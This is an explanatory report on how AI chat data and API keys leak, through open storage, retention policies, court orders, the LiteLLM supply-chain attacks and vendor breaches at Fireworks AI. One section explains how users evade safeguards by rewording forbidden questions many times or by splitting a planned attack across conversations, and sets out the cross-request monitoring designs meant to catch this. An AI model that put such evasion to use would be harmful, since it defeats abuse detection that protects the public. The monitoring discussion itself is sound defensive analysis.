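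Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to various companies' models, stored its data with Google Firebase, a platform for building apps. The storage was open only to "authenticated" users, but Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become one, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. This let a researcher who goes by Harry access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including complete chat histories and the names people had given their chatbots. He analysed a sample of a million messages.

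Harry reported the flaw on 20 January 2026, and the app's owner, the Turkish firm Codeway, fixed it within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. He found the same flaw in 103 of 200 apps he tested. The storage needs a rule that gives each user access only to their own files, because with a stricter login alone, any genuine customer could still have read everyone else's chats.

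### Logging less

Operators can keep log stores off the public internet, require a login and regularly scan their own addresses. But a single mistake exposes everything in the store, so it also helps to store less. For most faults, engineers need the time, the model, the number of tokens and the error code, not the conversation. Software can remove many API keys before it writes a log line because they have recognisable formats, but a confidential lease has no such format. The safer default is therefore to leave prompts out and record them only for a specific purpose.

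A service that logs the full text of a million requests a day and keeps it for 30 days stores 30 million prompts. If it records the text only for the 1% of requests that fail and deletes it after three days, it stores 30,000. But engineers who notice a rare fault two weeks later may no longer have the prompt that caused it.

### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI offers zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing, only to eligible API customers (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). ZDR does not cover people who use ChatGPT on a free or personal paid plan.

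OpenAI puts the promise into practice by leaving customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and ignoring any instruction to store a response. One of its main interfaces otherwise stores responses for at least 30 days by default. Customers can also choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, under which OpenAI leaves prompts and answers out of the monitoring logs but continues to offer features that store them. Several kinds of data remain under ZDR, at least for a time:

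| Data | What OpenAI does under ZDR |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs | Leaves them out |
| Responses that a request asks it to store | Does not store them |
| KV cache | May keep it in encrypted form on the processor's machine for up to 24 hours |
| Spoken answers | Keeps them for an hour so that the conversation can continue |
| Answers to requests that run in the background | Keeps them on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect them |
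| Uploaded files, saved conversations and batches of requests | May store them, because ZDR does not cover these features |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Keeps them for manual review |
| Account, billing and usage data without prompts or answers | Does not treat it as customer content |
| Text sent to an outside tool | Leaves it to the tool operator's policy |

A customer can therefore have ZDR and still store a confidential document with OpenAI by uploading it through a feature that ZDR doesn't cover. The customer's engineers have to check each feature they use, as well as the account setting.

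ZDR also does not protect a request while it is being processed. An intruder like the one at NEAR AI could read the request then, regardless of what the provider does with it afterwards. The provider's promise does not bind an aggregator or the customer's own software, either of which may log the same text.

Customers cannot check from outside whether a provider keeps a promise of zero data retention (ZDR). The inference provider Fireworks kept data despite promising not to, and prompts marked for ZDR have turned up in stolen data. ZDR still removes a real risk when the provider carries it out properly, because thieves and courts cannot obtain records that the provider did not keep.

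### When a court stops deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI asked her to reconsider or narrow the order, and she refused within days (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*).

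The order required OpenAI to keep conversations deleted by users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and the judge approved the agreement on 9 October 2025 (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI could resume normal deletion for chats from 26 September onward. It still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving outputs from certain accounts agreed on by both sides. A chat that a user in the United States deleted in July 2025 was therefore not erased when the order ended.

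In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI, in the same case, to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The 2025 order had dealt with what OpenAI must keep, not what the other side could examine.

### The argument for keeping conversations

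Since June 2026, Anthropic has applied the 30-day storage rule for its most capable models even to businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR). Those businesses could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn on retention wherever they used the new ones. Anthropic argued that some misuse shows up only across many requests, so detecting it requires stored content. It said it therefore needs logs for its strongest models, because their misuse could do the most harm.

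The major providers agree on the first premise. If each rewording of a forbidden question has one chance in 500 of getting past the safeguards, trying 500 rewordings gives a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a subtler example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from a defender, but together they may point to a planned attack.

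Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of a thief who uses an enterprise customer's credentials. The provider may notice the theft only if it can compare the thief's requests with the customer's normal behaviour. Anthropic wrote that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse but did not say how many cases it could have found only by storing conversations. Retention plausibly helps catch misuse, but outsiders cannot judge how much.

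The second premise is more doubtful because it combines several claims. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, accepts that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says the disagreement is about how much of the original text a system needs and who should hold it. To catch someone who sends 500 rewordings, a provider could count refused requests per account and discard the prompts. That would not work for Houze's example, since neither question would necessarily be refused. If the system had kept only the label "software question", it could not re-examine the first conversation when the second arrived. A detailed summary might be enough, but it would be nearly as sensitive as the text.

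Some monitoring therefore does seem to need stored content, but the provider does not have to be the one who stores it.

### Who should hold the stored text

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor across requests while keeping its zero data retention (ZDR) promise. Prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related conversations together and send OpenAI a limited signal with the type and severity of any suspected misuse. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the conversation with OpenAI, for example to appeal a suspension. OpenAI also announced a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.

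Anthropic's 30-day rule led many businesses to decline to use Claude Fable 5, one of the models it covers, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

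In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them without anyone at Anthropic reading the conversations. Anthropic does not charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

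Both designs still store the text, but in a different place. This weakens Anthropic's original case for holding the logs itself, but it does not show that monitoring can work without logs. The DeepLearning.AI article also objects that "our employees can't see it" does not mean "our systems can't see it". Software has to decrypt a conversation to check it, wherever the conversation is stored. When the article appeared, neither company had explained in detail how its software would do this or published an independent audit. Nor had either said whether a court could demand the logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

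A provider that keeps 30 days of conversations from thousands of businesses is an attractive target for attackers. Storing the conversations in the customers' own accounts limits the damage from any one break-in, but each customer then has to configure its storage correctly, and 302.ai is an example of how that can go wrong. Large banks can probably manage their storage better than small firms can.

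A company's security team is well placed to notice a thief using its API key, but an alert sent only to the company may achieve little if its own managers are misusing the model. OpenAI receives a signal that lets it act in that case without reading the text. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what signal it would receive, though its enforcement systems still apply.

### Where the rules stand

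By late November 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed Private Safety Processing as an option for customers with ZDR and referred to a technical white paper. OpenAI also reserved the right to make particular models unavailable with ZDR for particular customers, after written notice. Under one alternative, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. Under another, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep flagged content and let staff read it. OpenAI's ZDR is therefore conditional, though by default OpenAI still stores less than Anthropic does.

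Anthropic's 30-day minimum retention period remained the default for six models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them as three versions each of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable, which is generally available. While Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was rolling out in phases, Anthropic was offering eligible businesses temporary zero data retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications.

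That temporary offer makes it harder to argue that the strongest models can never run safely without stored conversations. Anthropic can reply that it selected these businesses, that its classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and that it can withdraw the offer if someone misuses it. But a trustworthy business can still have its credentials stolen, a risk Anthropic itself gave as a reason for retention. During the transition, Anthropic is accepting some of that risk to keep customers who would otherwise not use the models.

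## Third-party libraries: flawed code and malicious releases

An operator that keeps few logs and closes its internal ports can still lose its secrets through a library its engineers installed. A library runs with the same access as the program that uses it, so malicious code in the library can read that program's API keys and prompts. Most libraries also depend on other libraries, so an engineer who installs one may be running code from dozens of projects.

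### Honest bugs, old versions and malicious releases

Some libraries leak data through unnoticed bugs, like the redis-py bug behind the ChatGPT leak. The open-source library LiteLLM had such a bug in March 2026. According to LiteLLM, when an operator added a custom safety check, the software could write callers' API keys in plain text to its spending logs and monitoring records. Its developers did not know how long this had been happening.

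Other leaks happen because an operator keeps running an old version after the developers have published a fix. LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 contained CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the code that checks callers' API keys that let an attacker insert commands into a database query. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw, but anyone still running 1.83.6 had a weakness that attackers could look up.

Attackers can also publish a new version of a genuine library with malicious code added, as they did with LiteLLM on 24 March 2026. People who installed it got the newest version of the correct library from the official download site.

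Companies usually check their libraries with a vulnerability scanner, which looks up each installed version in a database of known flaws. The scanner misses a new malicious release because the database has no entry for it until someone discovers the attack. OSV's entry for the LiteLLM malware, for example, links to the discoverers' article and LiteLLM's own notice, so it came after both. Scanners also usually advise replacing a flawed library with its newest version, and on the morning of the malicious LiteLLM release, following that advice meant installing the malware.

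### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through one such security scanner, the open-source Trivy, which many developers run automatically each time they build a release. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the start of the attack to 19 March. A group known as TeamPCP changed version labels in one of Trivy's code repositories so that they pointed to a malicious release. Builds that used those labels then downloaded the attackers' code.

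LiteLLM used an automated system to test and scan its code and upload finished releases to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programs get their libraries. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe the setup. The system installed the scanner Trivy without fixing the version and ran every step in one shared environment, which also held permanent publishing credentials, including the one for PyPI. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read a publishing token that scanning did not require. Running the scan in a separate environment would have kept the token out of its reach.

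It is uncertain exactly where the credentials were stolen. Snyk places the theft on GitHub's build service, while Dholakia and Jaff write that everything ran on CircleCI, a different service. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* treats the machine and route as unconfirmed. The accounts agree that the attackers then used the credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code. The project's GitHub page showed no matching releases.

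### Code that ran whenever Python started

In version 1.82.7, the attackers put their code in a file belonging to LiteLLM's gateway, and it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file called litellm_init.pth. Python reads .pth files whenever it starts, mainly to find additional library locations, but it also executes certain lines in them. The malware therefore ran even when a developer started a Python program unrelated to LiteLLM. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) points out that installing the package was enough to trigger the theft.

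FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) lists what the malware looked for:

- SSH keys, which engineers use to log in to servers
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds
- database passwords, and API keys in configuration files
- the history of commands typed on the machine
- cryptocurrency wallets

The malware encrypted the data it collected so that only the attackers could decrypt it, then sent it to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. Victims who had recorded the traffic therefore could not use it to see what had been stolen. If the malware was running in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers under common management, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a backdoor on every machine. Deleting LiteLLM afterwards did not remove the backdoor.

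A programming error by the attackers exposed the attack. The start-up file launched a second Python process to do the stealing. This process also read the start-up file, so it launched another, and the number of processes grew until the machine crashed. This happened to an engineer at FutureSearch, which makes an AI research product. LiteLLM was on the machine because a plugin for the programming tool Cursor depended on it. The engineer traced the crash with help from Claude Code, and FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI.

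Version 1.82.7 had no start-up file, so it did not have this error. If the attackers had stopped there, or had tested 1.82.8 properly, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer. They may also have tried to slow the response. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public discussion on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and the project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". FutureSearch suspected that the attackers controlled that account.

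### How long the releases were available

Reports give figures from 40 minutes to five hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the time before PyPI quarantined the releases at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. Counting PyPI's intervals from LiteLLM's upload time produces this sequence:

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
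| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the releases |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both |

PyPI's figure is better because PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the records. LiteLLM's 40 minutes would mean that PyPI acted at 11:19, well before it received any report. An alert from NHS Digital puts the quarantine at 13:38, much closer to PyPI's time. The five-hour figure probably runs to the final deletion at 16:00. LiteLLM uses that later time when it tells people who may be affected to check their systems, which is sensible because a company's own package cache could keep supplying the malware after PyPI had blocked it.

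The download counts also differ because they cover different periods. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over a longer period. Neither figure is a count of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

### What the count of 2,500 organisations measures

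In August 2026, reports appeared that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of 433,909 files that the security firm Hudson Rock found. The archive included 118,829 copies of data from automated build machines, linked to 2,488 business domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, published a list that included Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. But SecurityWeek quotes CloudSEK's warning that its figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that the attackers compromised every organisation listed.

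LiteLLM may also account for only a small part of the total. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined the records and found that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. By then the attackers had been collecting data for five days, since the Trivy compromise. If SOCRadar is right, about 125 of the 2,500 organisations affected by the whole campaign first lost data during or after the LiteLLM release.

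Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI companies, is among the known victims. FutureSearch reported minimal damage to itself and no leak of user data. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months after the March attack, because their owners had not replaced them.

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, released in a separate campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. The malicious Python releases included version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library that customers of the French company Mistral use to call its models. Such a release endangers customers who install it even if the attackers never reach Mistral's servers. LiteLLM told its users they were safe because its software calls Mistral's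 API directly instead of using the library.

### Why a gateway is a valuable target

Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway that forwards their applications' requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider, using the company's keys. If a company has 20 applications that each use five providers, then without a gateway it might have up to 100 keys spread across them, and an attacker who breaks into one application gets five. With a gateway, the applications need no provider keys, and the company can replace a key in one place. But an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets access to all five providers and can read every prompt that passes through it.

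Trend Micro concluded that TeamPCP had not set out to attack AI systems specifically. Its malware collected whatever secrets it found, and gateways happened to hold many of them. Later attackers were more interested in the models themselves. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that after a second malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026, someone began testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals can use or resell such access while the victim pays the bill.

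Attackers can also easily enter some gateways without malware. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default master key or required no login. A flaw in one of LiteLLM's interfaces, CVE-2026-59822, let callers open a session on hundreds of servers with any made-up token. Operators can limit the damage by placing the gateway on a closed network and setting a spending cap on each provider key, although a cap does not protect the prompts.

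### A second malicious release, signed by LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its release system, began signing its container images and adopted short-lived publishing credentials. On 21 October 2026, the improved system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that someone at LiteLLM had published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. With that token, the attacker could change any of the company's repositories, and went on to steal tokens from two more engineers.

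The attacker first proposed a change to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The proposal failed because the system's repository required approvals the attacker could not get. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction, started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

The release appeared at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI froze it by 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the container images by 14:20. Martin cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The new malware also ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports a credential stealer in a .pth file and a backdoor in a second start-up file. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

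### What each defence would have stopped

The two attacks used different routes, so they show fairly well what each defence can do.

An engineer can pin every library by recording its exact version and a hash of its contents in a lock file. The installer then refuses anything else. This would have kept both malicious releases out of existing systems until someone chose to update. In March, it did protect users of LiteLLM's official container image, which pinned its libraries. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version. The pins must also cover indirect dependencies, since LiteLLM reached FutureSearch through another tool. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them did not restrict its version enough to exclude the malware.

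The hash matters because a version label can be moved to different code, as the attackers did with Trivy. Labels on container images can be moved too. In October, operators who pulled LiteLLM's "latest" image received the malware, while those who had pinned an earlier image by its hash did not.

Installers such as pip and uv can enforce a waiting period by refusing releases younger than, say, three days. PyPI quarantined the March releases in about two and a half hours and a malicious version of telnyx, another library in the same campaign, in 3 hours and 42 minutes. The October release lasted less than two hours on PyPI. Waiting even one day would have avoided all three. It might not have protected LiteLLM itself, because by Snyk's dates its build system ran the compromised Trivy five days after the attackers altered it.

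If everyone waits to install new releases, no early users will be left to discover malware, and the March discovery depended on an early user whose machine crashed. But security researchers also scan new packages on PyPI without waiting for victims, and PyPI automatically quarantines a package when enough of its trusted reporters flag it, which is how it stopped the telnyx release. The loss of early users is a reason to fund such scanning more than a reason for a company to test new releases on systems that hold its secrets.

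**Short-lived publishing credentials.** Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, developers store no permanent token. PyPI checks that an upload request comes from a particular project's release system, then issues a token that soon expires. This would have stopped the March attackers from stealing a token from LiteLLM and using it later from their own computers. However, the malicious Trivy ran in the same environment as the publishing step and might have requested a new token itself, so the scheme works best when each step runs separately. It did not help in October because the attacker published through the genuine release system.

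**Signed provenance.** A release can carry a signed record of the system that built it and the source code it came from. The March releases came from outside LiteLLM's build system, so they could not have carried a valid record. But LiteLLM did not yet supply such records, so a user who required one would also have had to reject its genuine releases. In October, malicious code carried a valid signature. Provenance proves a release's origin, which is of little use when the attacker controls that origin. Users would have needed to compare the code with the previous version, and few have time to do this for every library.

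A software bill of materials lists every library in a product, including indirect dependencies. It would not have blocked either malicious LiteLLM release, but it would have shortened the search for affected products afterwards. LiteLLM had to publish scripts that searched companies' old build records for the two versions. An operator with a current list could have checked its products with one query. Such lists often leave out developers' laptops and tools that run only during a build, where the March attackers found many of the secrets they stole.

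**Limits on outgoing traffic.** A gateway needs to contact only a few model providers and its own database. If the network had blocked all other destinations, the March malware could still have collected secrets but could not have sent them to the attackers' address. A denylist would not have been enough, because the attackers had only just started using that address. Allowing only approved destinations is practical for a server with a fixed job, but much harder on a developer's laptop, where people legitimately visit new sites all day. Malware can also try to send data through a permitted service.

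If all of these fail, the operator has to replace every secret that the machine could reach. LiteLLM's experience in October shows the risk of missing one, since a single unrevoked key was enough to start the attack.

### Waiting or patching at once

A company that waits three days before installing any update also waits three days for security fixes. This delay is a real risk for gateways such as LiteLLM. *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026), published by Tetrate, which sells a competing product, notes that the US agency CISA has listed two LiteLLM flaws as exploited. One of them, CVE-2026-42271, let anyone with an API key run commands on the server. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made delays riskier, because an attacker can use one to turn a published fix into a working attack before most users have updated.

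Pinning has the same drawback. In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a later verified release. Version 1.82.6 was free of malware, but LiteLLM later disclosed a database flaw that affected it. Operators who left that version pinned could still lose their keys through this flaw.

The usual compromise is to delay ordinary updates but let security fixes through immediately. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose library updates, already do this by default. The exception gives attackers a reason to disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix, so it should require an advisory in an independent database, not just a note in the library's own release notes. An operator can sometimes delay a security fix too, by disabling the vulnerable feature or blocking access to it until the waiting period ends.

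Haste can also weaken developers' safeguards against malicious releases. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office before it published a release. Earlier in the week of the October attack, it had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to approve a release. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but this would have left more conspicuous traces.

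LiteLLM has since opened a private registry, where it releases fixes for the most severe flaws before making the fixes public. Customers with access can update before attackers see the change. Everyone else runs the flawed version for longer without knowing about the flaw, and any company that receives the fix early may leak it.

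## Vendors, resellers and stolen secrets

An operator can check every library it installs and still lose customers' data through a company it has hired. Analytics firms, cloud hosts, support desks and other inference providers receive some of its data or hold some of its keys. The operator delegates trust to these companies, so an intruder at one of them can do whatever the operator allowed that company to do. The data is therefore only as safe as the least secure company that holds a copy.

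### Who can read a prompt on its way to the model

Suppose Ana's law firm uses an app that summarises leases. The app's maker has no model of its own, so it sends each lease to an aggregator. The aggregator forwards it to an inference provider, which runs the model on machines rented from a cloud host. Four companies then handle the lease:

| Company | What it does | Can it read the lease? | Secrets it typically holds |
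|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | Stores the lease and assembles the prompt | Yes | Users' session tokens and a key for the aggregator |
| Aggregator | Chooses a provider and forwards the prompt | Yes | Keys for many providers |
| Inference provider | Runs the model | Yes, at least during processing | Customers' API keys and keys to storage that customers share with it |
| Cloud host | Supplies the machines | Usually possible in principle, though its own rules normally forbid it | Control over the machines and disks |

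Each connection in this chain may be encrypted so that someone listening between two companies cannot read the prompt, but each company can read it after decrypting it. The aggregator, for example, decrypts the prompt, checks which model Ana's app requested, and encrypts the prompt again for the provider.

A reseller may take the aggregator's place, selling access to other companies' models under its own name. Like an aggregator, it can read prompts, and its customers may not know where it sends their prompts. Ana's firm has a contract only with the app's maker and may never learn that the other three companies are involved.

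Each extra company adds risk. If each of the four had a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposed the lease, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. In practice breaches are not independent, because one breach at an inference provider can affect many apps at once.

### Mixpanel and the data around the prompt

Some vendors never see prompts but still receive data about the people who write them. OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to measure how developers used the website for its API. In November 2025, attackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). They exported a file about OpenAI's users. It contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring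 websites, and the ID numbers of users and organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suffers a data leak after third-party analytics vendor Mixpanel was compromised*.

According to OpenAI, the file contained no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. It could still help a thief obtain a key. Someone who knows a developer's name, email address and organisation number can write a convincing message that appears to come from OpenAI and asks the developer to log in and replace an expired key.

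Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (sources differ), and OpenAI told the public on 26 November. OpenAI initially said that the breach did not affect ChatGPT users. It later said that the breach affected a limited number of them who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the API website.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and stressed that nobody had breached its own systems. The attackers did get in through Mixpanel, but OpenAI had decided which data Mixpanel received. An analytics firm can usually count visits and clicks using a random number for each visitor, without names or email addresses. The operator then has to match the numbers to accounts itself when it wants to examine a particular customer's behaviour.

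### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI is an inference provider that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which summarises the company's bulletins, reports that the intruder had reached environment variables in evaluation jobs, which customers run to test how well a model performs a task. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to keep keys out of their code. The variables in these jobs included API keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks as secrets.

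When Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets or inference traffic. A month later, after investigating with help from Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks does not store payment card numbers.

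The November bulletin also described a separate intrusion. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an attacker used this access to enter those machines and run a program that exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, puts the number of files involved in the tens of thousands, some with customer data, citing one unnamed person. Development machines often have weaker protection than those that serve customers, because engineers need to experiment on them.

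Fireworks detected the October 24 intrusion the same day and saw no further successful entry into its customer-facing systems after October 25, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The company replaced credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and tightened its network. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their own datasets for some kinds of work.

Fireworks linked the early October intrusion to a criminal group that steals access to language models for money. It did not say who was behind the later one, or how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials.

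### What the intruders took from Fireworks' customers

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models in its product and to classify its users' AI chats. The classifications fed a feature called Insights, which shows companies how their staff use AI. Notion (2026) published a timeline in which the news became worse over a week:

| Date in November | Event |
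|---|---|
| 2, evening | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be synthetic test data |
| 3, by morning | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 | Fireworks warns that attackers may have accessed customer data |
| 8 | Fireworks confirms which data the attackers reached |
| 9 | Notion contacts the affected customers |

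The data included transcripts of chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, no label linked a transcript to its author or company, and the transcripts left out the results of any tools the model had used. This makes it harder to find a particular person's chats, but the text can still identify people, for example when a user has pasted in a signed contract. Notion advised customers to treat the transcripts as exposed and to replace any password or key they had typed into a chat.

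Fireworks told customers that its inference service applies zero data retention (ZDR) by default and that it had found no leak of prompts or answers from inference traffic. The Notion transcripts were nevertheless on its systems. Notion does not say in its notice how long Fireworks was supposed to keep them. As at OpenAI, ZDR for live requests does not necessarily cover stored datasets or other features.

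According to David, an attacker used a vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. Uber's alerts did not go off. Alerts that look for failed logins or unknown accounts don't detect an attacker who logs in successfully with an authorised account.

The attacker accessed Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and began to contain it. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the data connections. The investigation established on 13 October that someone had used the credentials to reach Uber's data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). Fireworks might have prevented this theft if it had been able to disable every credential that opened customers' storage on the day it found the intruder. Disabling them all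 requires a complete list of those credentials and interrupts work for customers the intrusion did not affect.

Uber's first public figures also understated the scale of the theft. EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) counted 7,870 people in notices from Rhode Island, Massachusetts and South Carolina. Three days later, Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026) reported a total of more than 149,000. Uber had found no misuse of the data by mid-November and offered drivers free credit monitoring, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026).

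The theft at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, spread furthest. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces it through several stages:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage folder. The folder held traces, which are records of coding agents' work, mostly from 2025. The users concerned had not switched on Cursor's privacy mode, so Cursor could use their sessions for training.
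2. An attacker obtained the key through Fireworks and copied the traces. A few of them contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. With those credentials, the attacker entered several online tools that Cursor's staff used. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that delivers extensions to Cursor's users.

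The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The public registry that supplies the extensions never contained the malware, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack. Cursor says that fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. The attacker still needed only a handful of those credentials to get from a vendor's storage folder to the computers of people who had never dealt with Fireworks.

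Unlike OpenAI and Notion, Cursor acknowledged that the incident involved data it had shared and credentials it had issued. Notion wrote that the incident "was not a breach of our systems".

All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, and the dates are consistent with that. But as David notes, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all of them. Different attackers may have bought or found credentials from the same theft.

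### A month of break-ins at developer platforms

Fireworks was one of many. On 30 October, Wiz researchers Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine platforms for building or running AI software that had disclosed incidents that month. The companies' own explanations varied:

| Platform | Date in October | What the company gave as the cause or purpose |
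|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Stolen credentials; signs of an "agent swarm" |
| Andromeda | 9 | Part of an industry-wide attack |
| Zeabur | 14 | Stolen credentials |
| Lightning AI | 15 | Stolen credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | An old system; signs of an "agent swarm"; an attempt at distillation |
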